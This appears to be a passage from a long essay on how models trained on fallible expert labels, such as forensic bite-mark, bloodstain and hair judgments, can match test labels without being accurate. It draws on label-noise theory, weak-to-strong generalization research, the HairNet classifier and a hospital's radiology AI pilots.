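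Such a model can be more accurate than the examiners who labeled its training data. If each examiner is right 80% of the time and the picture fully determines the answer, so that p is always 0 or 1, the labels for a given picture will be 20% or 80% "yes". The model can then be right every time by choosing the more common label. This effect explains Goldberg's 1970 result, in which simple formulas outperformed the clinicians they imitated.

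Diochnos explains that random flips also do not change the ranking of models. If a fraction r of the labels is flipped, a model will disagree with the labels at a rate of r + (1 − 2r) × its true error rate. With r at 20%, a model that is wrong on 5% of cases disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one that is wrong on 15% disagrees with 29%. The model with the lowest disagreement is still the best one, although even a perfect model would disagree with 20% of the labels.

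The model's probabilities are still too close to 50% (for example, 74% where it should be 90%), and the developer needs more data. If a fraction r of the labels are wrong, the gap that the model has to detect shrinks to 1 − 2r times its original size. With r at 40%, the gap is a fifth of its original size. Because the random variation in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, the developer then needs about 25 times as many labels.

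Some training methods perform poorly even when the label errors are random. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, simulated two overlapping classes, one nine times as common as the other, and randomly flipped 30% of the labels. With enough data, two standard methods performed fairly well, including one that assigns each case the most common label among the nearest training examples. Linear discriminant analysis, an older method that fits a bell curve to each class, had an error rate well above the best possible 7% however much data it had. It relies on how common each class is in the training data, and the flips had raised the rare class's apparent share from 10% to 34%.

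The whole argument also depends on the error rate r being below one half, and a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether it is. Replacing the true share p with 1 − p and r with 1 − r leaves the observed share unchanged. So examiners who are right 80% of the time produce the same labels as examiners who are wrong 80% of the time in a world where every true answer is reversed. A developer who assumes the examiners are mostly right needs other evidence for that, such as a black-box study.

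### Flips that depend on the case

Real examiners find some cases harder than others, and they may be readier to make one kind of mistake than the other. Cannings and colleagues allow for both. Let m be the chance that examiners miss a true "yes" and f the chance that they give a false one, where both can vary from case to case. The observed share of "yes" labels becomes:

observed share = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − m − f)p

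Cannings and colleagues prove when wrong labels leave the best decision unchanged. If the image fully determines the correct answer, their condition is that examiners must be right more than half the time on that kind of case. Even if examiners average 89% accuracy over the whole collection, the condition fails for a kind of bruise that most of them get wrong.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers labels whose chance of being wrong varies with the case but not with the true answer. Such errors leave the best decision unchanged, provided that chance stays below one half for every case. Errors that favor one answer can change the decision when the picture leaves some doubt. Suppose the true answer is "yes" for 60% of stains of some type, and cautious examiners miss 30% of the true "yes" answers but give a false "yes" on only 5% of the rest. They are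 wrong on just 20% of these stains, but only 44% of their labels are "yes", so a model trained on those labels will answer "no" where "yes" is more likely.

In the worst case, m and f add up to one. The term with p then drops out of the formula, and the observed share is f whatever the value of p. This happened in the ten invented bite mark cases in the first section, where examiners said "yes" 60% of the time whether or not the suspect was the biter. If such examiners labeled a million more cases, 60% of the labels would be "yes" whether most of the suspects were guilty or none were. No algorithm can recover p from labels that don't depend on it. A developer would need information from another source, and the photographs may not provide it, since one set of teeth left 23 different marks on cadavers.

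Developers sometimes test whether a training method tolerates bad labels by randomly flipping some labels in a clean dataset. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) argues that any such test overstates the method's robustness, because flips do the most damage when they depend on the features of the case. A method that tolerates 30% random flips may fail with far fewer errors if they all involve one kind of injury.

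### Two professions with one error rate

Developers often try to improve their labels by having several examiners judge each case and taking the majority answer. The argument for this goes back to a 1785 theorem by the French mathematician Condorcet about majority votes on questions with two answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the theorem holds that if voters are competent and independent, larger groups are more often right than smaller ones, and the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows. *Jury Theorems* calls the claim about certainty "the infallibility thesis".

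How much of this survives depends on how the errors are distributed, which an average error rate can't show. For example, the members of two hypothetical professions might each be wrong on about 11% of yes-or-no judgments, close to the rate for bloodstain analysts.

In the hard-case profession, some cases are harder than others. Examiners make mistakes independently of one another, erring on 35% of judgments in the hardest fifth of cases and 5.3% in the rest. In the taught-rule profession, every examiner learned a rule that is wrong for a tenth of cases. The rule misleads 90% of examiners on those cases, and 2.5% of judgments on the remaining cases are wrong. The table also includes a baseline in which all cases are equally difficult.

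| Profession | Judgments wrong | Second examiner repeats an error | Majority of nine wrong | Majority of a huge group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases equally difficult | 11% | 11% | 0.15% | Almost never |
| Hard-case | 11% | 24% | 3% | Almost never |
| Taught-rule | 11% | 73% | 10% | 10% |

In the hard-case profession, nearly all the wrong majorities come from the hardest fifth of cases. Nine examiners who each have a 35% chance of error will produce a wrong majority on about 17% of those cases, or about 3% of all cases. Adding examiners still helps, because each is more likely to be right than wrong on every case. With 101 examiners, the majority would be wrong on fewer than one case in a thousand.

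In the taught-rule profession, voting removes the scattered errors (2.5%) and leaves the rest. It slightly increases errors on the cases where the rule fails, because one examiner in ten gets those right but the majority never does. A developer could pay for nine opinions per case and see these examiners agree much more often than those in the hard-case profession do on their difficult cases, yet only reduce the share of wrong labels from 11% to 10%.

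Training a model on many labels has much the same effect as taking a vote. A model that sees thousands of similar cases, each with a single label, learns the proportion of each answer and can pick the more likely one. With enough data, a model trained on the hard-case labels could be right on almost every case, while one trained on the taught-rule labels would learn the rule.

### Why hard cases look like collusion

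The examiners in the hard-case profession have never met, and nobody taught them anything false. Yet when one of them makes a mistake, a second has a 24% chance of making it too, more than double the average error rate. This happens because the hardest fifth of cases produces 62% of all mistakes, so a case that one examiner got wrong is probably one of the hard ones.

To put this generally, let e be the chance of an error on a given case, and let ē be its average over all cases. Two independent examiners both err on a case with probability e². The average of e² is ē² plus the variance of e, so

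chance that a second examiner repeats an error = ē + (variance of e)/ē

The variance is zero, and the repeat rate equals the average error rate, only when every case is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee developed a model of this kind in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software* (1985). Engineers had hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote, but the model showed that even independently written programs tend to fail together. When programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, more than one version failed on the same test substantially more often than would be expected if the failures were independent. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the model and found that diverse methods reduce the chance of simultaneous failure. For labels,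 this would favour a panel of examiners who learned different techniques over a larger panel from one school.

The bloodstain results look much more like those of the hard-case profession than those of the taught-rule one. A second analyst repeated at most about a third of errors, and the majority was seldom wrong. The corresponding figures for the taught-rule profession were 73% and 10%.

The match isn't perfect, though. With as many voters per prompt as the study had, the hard-case profession would produce a wrong majority on fewer than 1% of cases, against 2.3% in the study. There were also four prompts on which at least 75% of analysts contradicted the known cause. That would practically never happen if the chance of error were 35% at most, so a few of the prompts must mislead most analysts in the same direction. (The comparison is rough, because real analysts could also answer "included",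 which the invented ones can't.)

Some of these shared errors may come from the analysts' unsettled vocabulary, which leads them to disagree about even the simplest stains. When Hicklin and colleagues showed analysts a single drop of blood on a smooth, level surface and asked whether it was spatter, 42 of 105 responses were "definitive" and 46 were "excluded". Analysts also wrongly excluded more than 35% of splash, projected and satellite patterns. A model trained on their labels would learn confused definitions as readily as false beliefs about how blood behaves.

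Experts' judgments can also fail to be independent because the experts all examine the same evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that Condorcet's assumption requires the truth to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In courtrooms and many expert panels it isn't, because the jurors or experts share a body of evidence. If a photograph makes a bloodstain from a cough look like one from a gunshot, a larger panel will establish more exactly how experts interpret the photograph, but it won't make that interpretation correct.

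### Students that outperform their teachers

Researchers have shown that models can do better than the sources of their labels, sometimes by a wide margin. Their experiments don't establish that a strong enough model will overcome every kind of mistake in those labels.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the person. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, which gave them a ceiling. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

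share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half.

On 22 sets of language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. The strongest student, GPT-4, typically recovered only about 25% with the weakest teacher, but nearly 80% when the loss included an extra term that rewarded confidence in its own answers. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

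Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model had already learned a great deal from its original training on text, so the labels mainly had to indicate which of its abilities the task called for. That explanation applies poorly to bite marks. A general model's training text contains plenty of forensic dentistry, but nobody has written down the true answers for it to learn.

Burns and colleagues also point out that with unlimited data, a student trained in the plain way should imitate its teacher perfectly, giving a recovered share of zero. They saw signs of this when the teacher was much weaker than the student. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data, as it picked up the teacher's errors. But larger students copied their teachers' errors less than smaller ones did, which surprised them and is somewhat reassuring.

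In their most relevant experiment, they held the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed only the kind of error. They represented each science question by features from a GPT-4-family model. In one version, the teacher was a simple model that used some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly. The student ended up barely more accurate than the teacher. In another version, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as that teacher's, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

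They then combined random and systematic error by adding random flips to the labels of an imitable teacher. The student reached roughly the accuracy the teacher had before the flips, removing the random error but keeping the systematic error, much as the formulas for random and case-dependent flips predict.

Burns and colleagues ran two further tests that made imitation even easier. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, students learned that pattern much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. When they added a sentence to every question giving the teacher's opinion, the average share recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. Even with the confidence term, which had recovered about 80% on the original tasks, the average was under 5%.

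An examiner's rule is probably easy to imitate. "A gap in the bruise means a missing tooth" depends on one visible feature, and a network that can recognize teeth marks at all should learn it. Similarly, Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have detailed representations of how people behave, so simply predicting the human answer may be easier for them than it was for the students in these experiments.

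### Chess players and their average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models on a different kind of expert judgment, the moves of amateur chess players on the website Lichess. They limited each model to games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the models could not have outperformed the best players they were trained on by imitation alone. A perfectly trained model plays each move as often as the players did, so its performance is the average of theirs, which can't exceed that of the best player. The gain came from lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly the model's output is weighted towards the most likely move. Suppose 40% of players find the strong move in a position and the rest split evenly among three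 different blunders. At the normal temperature, the model plays the strong move 40% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, it nearly always plays that move, because each blunder has a probability of only 20%.

This worked because the players blundered in different ways. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves and think this is probably why. Random blunders may roughly explain the gap between a 1000 player and a 1500 player, but they don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Where players at one level have all failed to understand something, their games don't give the model better moves to learn from. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not.

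In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea by simulating experts who each believed a mixture of true and false statements about fictional people and places. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

That is a large gain from such inaccurate experts, but it depends on how the experts were wrong. Abreu and colleagues drew each expert's errors independently, and each error could be any of many people or places. The right answer might get 20 votes out of 100 while the other 80 were scattered among different wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, all 80 would go to the same wrong answer, and the model would learn it. Most forensic labels offer only two or three choices, so the wrong votes would fall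 on just one or two answers.

Abreu and colleagues also say that people who aren't experts on a topic often share misconceptions about it, so a majority can't be relied on to correct them. A model may still do well if the people who know a subject write about it more than those who don't, as lawyers do about law. In forensic work, some examiners would have to be better than others at a particular kind of case and supply more of its labels, which can't happen if the whole profession learned the same rule.

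### What the later theory assumes

Since 2023, theorists have tried to explain when a student can beat its teacher. One line of work, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) develops, relates the gain to the "misfit", a measure of how far the student's predictions depart from the teacher's labels:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The bound is useful only if the remainder ε is small. A student that reproduces its teacher's labels exactly has a misfit of zero, so the bound does not guarantee that it will improve on the teacher, even though developers normally treat a close fit to the labels as success.

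Something therefore has to keep the student from fitting the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) says earlier theories rely on a student with greater capacity than the teacher, a complexity penalty that works differently from the teacher's, or training that stops before the student has fully absorbed the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training the student for too long. Stopping early helps if the truth is easier to learn than the mistakes, but the student could easily learn a simple wrong rule before a difficult truth.

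*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear models. The student can filter out much of a teacher's random variation, but the teacher's structural blind spots limit how well the student can do. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) give an example in which two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5. A student that learns from one set has an error of 3, while a student that learns from the other has an error of 6, which is worse than its teachers. The results differ because a student inherits its teachers' largest mistakes only if it can represent them.

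Some proposed remedies rely on confident answers. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) deals with teachers and data that share a systematic bias, such as too few examples from a minority group, and suggests retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. This may well help with that kind of bias. But a well-trained model of the taught-rule profession would give 90% probability to the wrong answer wherever the rule fails, while a model of the hard-case profession would give only 65% to the right answer on difficult cases. A filter that kept answers above 80% would therefore keep those wrong answers and discard the right ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that confidently wrong labels can completely destabilize a student's training when its cases differ from those its teacher learned on.

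Comparing examiners doesn't expose a shared mistake either. If two examiners give numerical scores, each score is the truth plus that examiner's error, and subtracting one from the other removes the truth along with any error they have in common. Li and Cai prove a general version of this by constructing two worlds in which the teachers' labels and the unlabeled data are identical but the truth differs, so that a teacher worth learning from in one world is harmful in the other. Without any correct labels, every procedure for telling whether the student will beat a given teacher is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, even with unlimited data. Statistical models can infer examiners' accuracy from their agreement only by making assumptions about how their errors are related.

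A fairly small number of correct labels may be enough to choose among teachers. Li and Cai find that the number needed depends on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student. There are always fewer of these differences than there are teachers. Their proof covers only students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes ordinary training of a large neural network.

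## How a test score can be mistaken for validation

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it on labeled cases, perhaps a fifth of the collection, that they kept out of training. They count how often the model's answers match the labels and report the result as "accuracy". This test exposes a model that has only memorized its training examples, but it doesn't expose mistakes in the labels, because the same profession labeled both the training and test cases. If examiners believe that a gap in a bruise means a missing tooth, that belief shapes the test labels too, and a model that has learned the rule scores a point each time it applies it.

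In the previous section's invented profession where examiners are taught a false rule, the rule misleads most of them on a tenth of cases. A model that learned to give the majority answer on every case would match 97% of the test labels but be right only 90% of the time. A model that was always right would match only 89% of the labels. A developer who compared these test scores would pick the first model, which had learned the false rule.

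### What a score implies about accuracy

If the developer knows how often the labels are right, they can calculate limits on how accurate the model can be. For a yes-or-no question, let q be the share of labels that are right and a the share of cases on which the model agrees with the label. The model is right when it agrees with a right label or disagrees with a wrong one.

Let x be the share of cases where the label is wrong and the model agrees with it. The model then agrees with a right label on a − x of the cases and disagrees with a wrong label on 1 − q − x of them, so

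true accuracy = (a − x) + (1 − q − x) = 1 + a − q − 2x

The test reveals a but not x. The largest possible x is 1 − q, when the model repeats every wrong label, and that gives an accuracy of a + q − 1. The smallest possible x is zero or a − q, whichever is larger, because the model can't agree with more right labels than there are. That gives an accuracy of 1 − |a − q|. So if a + q is at least 1, which it is whenever both are above one half,

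a + q − 1 ≤ true accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − q|

Suppose a model agrees with 98% of its labels, and 88.8% of the labels are right. In 1,000 cases, 888 labels are right and 112 are wrong, and the model disagrees with 20 labels. If all 20 disagreements correct a wrong label, the model is right 908 times. If all 20 depart from a right label, it is right 868 times. Its true accuracy is therefore between about 87% and 91%, even if it is advertised as 98% accurate.

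The 88.8% is the share of classifications in the bloodstain study that were not wrong, and it is generous because it counts inconclusive answers as right. Among definite answers, 17% were wrong, which puts q at 83%. The same model would then be right between 81% and 85% of the time. If q were 50%, as in the ten invented bite mark cases, the model would be right between 48% and 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

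| Share of labels that are right | True accuracy if the model agrees with 90% of labels | If it agrees with 98% | If it agrees with all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.8% | 79% to 99% | 87% to 91% | 89% |
| 83% | 73% to 93% | 81% to 85% | 83% |
| 50% | 40% to 60% | 48% to 52% | 50% |

The range of possible accuracy narrows as the score rises. A model that agrees with every label is exactly as accurate as the labels, while one that agrees with 90% of them might be considerably more or less accurate. A developer who raises the score from 90% to 98% is therefore bringing the model's accuracy closer to the examiners', which is an improvement only if the model was less accurate than they were. The bounds also hold for questions with more than two possible answers, but the upper bound is harder to reach because a model that disagrees with a wrong label may give a different wrong answer.

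None of this helps a developer who doesn't know q, and the test can't reveal it. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) addresses this situation, in which nobody has the right answers and people treat human labels as the truth. It distinguishes the annotators' accuracy from their agreement with one another and derives an upper bound on their average accuracy, in order to determine how confident one can be that a model beats the average annotator. An upper bound can show that examiners are less accurate than they think, but it can't establish that they are accurate.

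### HairNet's hundred per cent

HairNet, Airlie's hair classifier, has near-perfect reported scores. It makes two judgments that analysts normally make before comparing a crime-scene hair with a suspect's: whether the hair is human, and whether its root is suitable for a test of nuclear DNA, the kind that can identify a person. These are simpler than the comparison itself, which HairNet does not attempt and on which DNA contradicted nine of the FBI's 80 associations. In *A novel application of deep learning to forensic hair analysis methodology*, Airlie, Robertson and colleagues (2024) report 100% accuracy at telling human from non-human hair, and between 96% and 100% for roots, depending on how they grouped the root types.

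In a companion paper, *An evaluation of novice, expert and supervised machine learning model classifications* (2023), Airlie, Robertson and Brooks compared HairNet with 36 practising hair analysts and 36 novices. Airlie and her co-authors labeled each hair shaft as human or non-human by looking at the medulla, an air-filled channel along the middle of many hairs. The medulla is absent or takes up less than a third of the width in human hair, and takes up more in other animals' hair. Three forensic hair analysts then verified the labels, which the researchers "considered to be ground truth".

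Under this procedure, a human hair with an unusually wide medulla would be labeled "non-human", and a model that called it non-human would be marked correct. The one-third rule may well be good, but a score of 100% against it shows only that the model can apply the rule. The score would be the same if the rule were wrong for one person in twenty. Whoever collected the hairs could easily have made it possible to check the rule by recording whether each one came from a person or a dog.

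A root from a growing hair (anagen), or from one that has just stopped growing (catagen), looks like a ribbon and usually contains enough nuclear DNA to test. A root from a hair at the end of its growth cycle (telogen) may or may not. Type 1 telogen roots look like a cotton bud, and analysts consider them unsuitable. Type 2 and 3 roots have follicle cells stuck to them that may be rich in DNA, so the analyst needs a further step, such as staining the cell nuclei, to decide whether they are suitable. HairNet puts roots into these groups by their appearance. Scoring it against the test labels checks whether it recognizes the shapes that analysts call type 1 or type 2, but doesn't check whether those shapes predict if a DNA test will work.

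### How the comparison with experts worked

The participants classified 24 images online, 10 of shafts and 14 of roots. For each image, they could choose a category or "unable to determine". HairNet could not answer "unable to determine", so the researchers removed those answers from the participants' results when comparing them with the model's.

On the human hairs, the analysts gave 149 answers that matched the label, three that contradicted it and 28 "unable to determine". By the study's labels, they were right on 82.8% of all 180 answers, or 98% with the 28 removed. The same exclusion raises the figure for non-human hairs from 79.4% to 95%. Excluding these answers favored the analysts over the model, but it also hid the most important difference between them. Analysts declined to answer on about one shaft in six, while HairNet always gave an answer. In casework, HairNet would give those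 hairs a definite classification that a careful analyst would not have given.

The paper is wrong to say that machine learning models "do not have the capacity to be undecided". A classifier like HairNet normally calculates a probability for each category, and the developer can have the program return "unable to determine" when none of them is high enough. HairNet's developers could have added this option and measured how often the program returned that result.

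They also dropped two of the 24 images from the comparison, one because it contained several hairs and the other because part of it was blurred. They thought it would be inappropriate to judge HairNet on kinds of images it had not been trained on. That is reasonable for a study of what the model has learned so far, but less reasonable for a study of whether it is ready for use, because police submit tangled hairs and microscopes go out of focus. Leaving out the images most likely to cause trouble also conflicts with PCAST's request for test samples that resemble casework.

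To match the number of human participants, the researchers retrained HairNet 36 times and treated each copy as an independent participant. The copies are much less independent than 36 people are. If they learn from the same images and labels, they will pick up the same errors, and their agreement mainly shows that the training process gives consistent results. Counting each copy as a participant also makes the sample look bigger than it is. The test included at most ten shafts, which is too few to establish a low error rate no matter how many copies classified them. Airlie and her co-authors do acknowledge that a score of 100% can be a sign that the task is too limited, and they recommend more varied data.

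One result in the paper should have raised more doubt about the labels. For telogen types 2 and 3, the practising analysts matched the label in only 69.8% of their answers. They contradicted it in 25% and couldn't determine the type in the other 5%. The paper counts the 25% as the analysts' errors. Novices matched the label less often, in 54% of their answers, so training evidently makes some difference. But the labels came from people in the same profession who were looking for the same features. When a quarter of the answers from 36 analysts conflict with a label that three analysts approved, either the 36 are often wrong or the label sometimes is, and the study can't show which.

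The meaning of the 96% to 100% scores depends on how many of the labels are right. If 95% of the root labels are right, a model that agrees with 96% of them is right between 91% and 99% of the time. If only 75% are right, it is right between 71% and 79% of the time. Analysts agreed much more about other roots, and none contradicted the label on an anagen or catagen root, so those labels are probably reliable as descriptions of shape. The labels are most doubtful for the roots where the decision about DNA testing is hardest.

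### The check that was available

A laboratory can photograph a root, try to extract DNA from it and record whether it gets a usable profile. That result doesn't depend on the analyst's opinion of the root's shape, so it would test the claim that shape indicates suitability.

The 2023 evaluation reports no DNA typing of its hairs. The abstract of the original HairNet paper mentions none either, and states that creating training and testing data "requires expert human judgement". On that evidence, HairNet's published scores measure how well it reproduces analysts' classifications, not how often it correctly predicts a successful DNA test. It might predict that very well, since follicle cells contain DNA and researchers have linked the state of the root to the yield, but these scores don't show whether it does.

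A single accuracy figure also counts the two possible mistakes equally, although their consequences are very different. Airlie and colleagues point out that sending an unsuitable root for testing has little effect on a case, while rejecting a suitable one is the worst outcome, because the laboratory may lose the chance to identify someone. A laboratory that trusts the classification won't test the rejected root, so it won't discover the mistake in its routine work.

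Airlie's thesis describes HairNet as an "objective method". A trained model gives the same answer every time for the same image, which analysts don't always do. In PCAST's terms, that makes it repeatable, but checking its accuracy would still require the DNA result.

### Five tools in a hospital

Hospital managers have run into the same problem with test scores in radiology, where feedback is much better than in hair analysis. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed the radiology department of a large American hospital for 11 months in 2019 while it decided whether to adopt five AI tools. They sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 interviews. Most of the managers they observed were radiologists.

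The managers began with the developers' published scores. For most of the tools, this was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that the developers labeled diseased than to one they labeled healthy. (The brain tumor tool had a comparable measure of how well two outlines overlap.) An AUC of 1 means that the model ranks every case labeled diseased above every case labeled healthy. Like plain accuracy, the AUC compares the model's output only with the labels.

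All five scores looked good enough to justify a trial, so the department ran its own pilot studies, but none of the tools met expectations.

| Tool | Developers' labels | Reported score | Labels in the hospital's pilot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | Average of three pediatric radiologists | 0.989 | Average of two pediatric radiologists | Went forward |
| Outline of a brain tumor on MRI | An expert's drawing, revised by a neuroradiologist | 0.79 to 0.91 | One senior neuroradiologist | Went forward |
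| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | Four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97 | Consensus of two chest radiologists | Went forward |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | Biopsy results | 0.93 | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |
| Breast lesions on ultrasound | Pathology, or a diagnosis at one-year follow-up | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |

When the managers looked for an explanation, they examined the tools first and then began to question the experts. Radiologists estimate bone age, for example, by finding the closest match to a child's hand in an atlas of X-rays, and hospitals use different atlases. A model trained on one atlas will give different estimates from a radiologist who uses another, even if neither makes a mistake. One manager wondered whether the department's opinions were a fit standard for any machine, and admitted, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." For the chest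 tool, the managers relabeled an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed which patients' X-rays would move up the queue.

They also found that radiologists made some of the readings used for the mammogram tool without seeing the patients' earlier images. The developers wanted a fair comparison with a model that saw only the current images. In practice, a radiologist who ignored earlier images would be committing malpractice, so a model that outperforms these readings may not outperform radiologists at work.

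Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the labels captured experts' "know-what", their final answers, but left out their "know-how", the ways they cope with uncertainty by consulting old images, clinical notes and colleagues. This helps explain why a tool can match an expert's answers on a cropped image and still disappoint, but it is weaker evidence that the developers' labels were wrong. The hospital scored the pilots mostly against its own radiologists, so a poor result could mean that the tool was wrong, that the radiologists were wrong, or that the two followed different conventions. For the two breast tools, the developers' labels came from biopsies, pathology or follow-up, while the hospital relied largely on one radiologist's opinion, so the hospital's test had worse labels than the developers had used.

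At least one of the failures could be detected without labels. The brain tumor tool marked part of a patient's scalp as tumor and missed important parts of the actual tumor. Its developers had trained it on research-quality images, and the hospital's images were messier. This was an ordinary failure to generalize, and better labels for the original images would not have fixed it.

Lebovitz and colleagues go further and argue that where knowledge is highly uncertain, know-how is the only available measure of quality. Relying on know-how may be tolerable in radiology, where a missed cancer eventually becomes apparent and radiologists can adjust their practice. It would be a bad approach for bite-mark analysis, because a model that faithfully followed the dentists' procedure would repeat their errors.

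The hospital still went ahead with three of the tools, for sensible reasons. The existing way of measuring brain tumors was so poor that one manager thought almost anything would improve on it. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays. They would still read every one, so a false alarm would do little harm. The managers had stopped treating the scores as proof of accuracy and were asking what would happen when a tool was wrong.

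### Constructed labels and independent checks

Even a biopsy involves a pathologist's judgment, so one might doubt that any label deserves to be called the truth. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that every ground truth is a human construction. Somebody decides what to observe, which features to record, what the categories are and who assigns them, and different decisions would have produced different labels. They apply this argument to direct measurement, expert interpretation, crowdsourced answers and synthetic data. They want developers to document these choices and, where possible, build several sets of labels for the same problem and compare the results.

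Labels can reflect choices that later users of a dataset can't see. A mushroom dataset that is popular for testing classifiers took its labels from a field guide. The person who prepared it put mushrooms of "unknown edibility" in the poisonous class and kept no record of which ones they were. That caution makes sense for someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom, but every model trained on the dataset since then has learned to treat unknown edibility as poisonous. Black-box studies treat "inconclusive" in a similar way.

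In another example, researchers trained a model to sort Martian terrain into 14 types, and it reached 74% accuracy. When they merged the 14 types into five, a newly trained model reached 92%. Much of the gain came from making the task easier. Högberg and colleagues say that neither set of categories is inherently right, and that the choice between them depends on which distinctions matter for choosing a landing site. HairNet's root scores also depend on how the root types are grouped, so they should be read with the same caution.

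The claim that labels are constructed is correct, and it is useful against the idea that a label becomes a fact because an expert supplied it. But it doesn't separate good labels from bad ones. A bite mark opinion and a biopsy result are both constructed, and someone defending a collection of bite mark labels could point this out without addressing whether the labels are any good. The two differ in whether anything outside the examiners' judgment could show that a label is wrong.

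Evidence can contradict a mushroom's label. A chemist can look for the toxin, and a person who eats a mushroom labeled "edible" may fall ill. A tumor that grows over the following year can contradict a radiologist's label of "benign," although one of the hospital's managers noted that a study has to wait at least that long to count its false negatives. A root that analysts call unsuitable can yield a full DNA profile. People still make choices about each check, such as how complete a DNA profile has to be to count as a success, but once they have made those choices, they can't choose the result.

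Some labels have no such check because they are conventions. If "telogen type 2" means only a root with a certain appearance, then trained analysts decide what belongs in the category, and a model that agrees with them 98% of the time has passed the appropriate test. People go wrong when they use such a label as a prediction, for example that a root will yield DNA, without noticing that this is a different question. A bite mark opinion, by contrast, is a factual claim, since the suspect's teeth either made the mark or didn't.

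This also applies to the advice to build several sets of labels and compare them. If three groups of forensic dentists label the same photographs, the developer gets three scores and a better idea of how much dentists disagree. The developer can learn how often the other labels are right if one of the sets comes from an experiment in which the researcher knows whose teeth made each mark. That rate is the q that the accuracy bounds require.

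## How a model gives untested judgments new authority

Training a model on forensic dentists' opinions does not test whether those opinions are right, but people may still find the model's output more convincing than a dentist's word. Laundering here means this gain in credibility without any new test of accuracy. It can happen without anyone being dishonest, because each step can look like routine work to the person taking it.

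### From "possible" to 80%

A researcher made a bloodstain by coughing onto cardboard. Of the 43 analysts who judged it, only four correctly ruled out an impact pattern. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on these answers and on similar ones about similar stains.

The developer first has to store each answer as a label, which is a single word in a spreadsheet. An analyst's report, by contrast, names its author and often includes reservations, which a lawyer can question the author about. If the developer drops the undecided answers, the data will omit the 23 analysts who were unsure, who were the largest group.

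Training then turns the remaining 20 opinions into an 80% probability of impact. This figure estimates what share of the analysts who are willing to give a definite answer would say "impact". On a screen beside the photograph, however, "impact: 80%" looks like the probability that somebody was struck or shot.

The laboratory or the vendor may call this output objective, as Airlie's thesis does with HairNet. This is partly fair, because the program is consistent and its output doesn't change if a detective mentions that the suspect has confessed. But many people will take "objective" to mean that no one's opinion is involved, although the output is based on the opinions of 20 people, 16 of whom were wrong.

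Other researchers then cite the program's score. The original paper may explain where the labels came from, but a review of a hundred papers will probably give each one a line or two, and the explanation is easy to cut.

Finally, an analyst runs the program on a new case, finds that it agrees, and reports this as confirmation. The invented profession whose members all learned a false rule shows how little such agreement can be worth. A model that has learned their majority answer is wrong on the tenth of cases where the rule fails, as are 90% of the examiners, and right on the rest, as are 97.5% of them. So for a yes-or-no question:

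both wrong = 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% of cases

both right = 0.90 × 0.975 = 87.75% of cases

chance that an agreed answer is wrong = 9 / (9 + 87.75) ≈ 9.3%

An examiner working alone is wrong about 11% of the time, so the model's agreement barely lowers the chance of error. Someone who mistook the model for an independent second opinion with a 10% error rate would put the chance that both are wrong when they agree at about 1.4%, but the true figure is nearly seven times higher.

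### How fifty volunteers became "the perpetrators"

Papers in forensic dentistry show how a claim can lose its limits as others repeat it. In *Bite Mark Identification Using Neural Networks* (2011), Mahasantipiya, Yeesarapat and colleagues recruited 50 people in Thailand aged 18 to 25, with a full set of front teeth and no braces. Each volunteer bit into dental wax in five positions from a list that included standing with the chin up and lying face down. The researchers photographed the 250 bites and took 34 measurements from the marks of the lower teeth, such as the distance between the canines and the curve of the arch. They trained a small neural network to identify each biter from these measurements.

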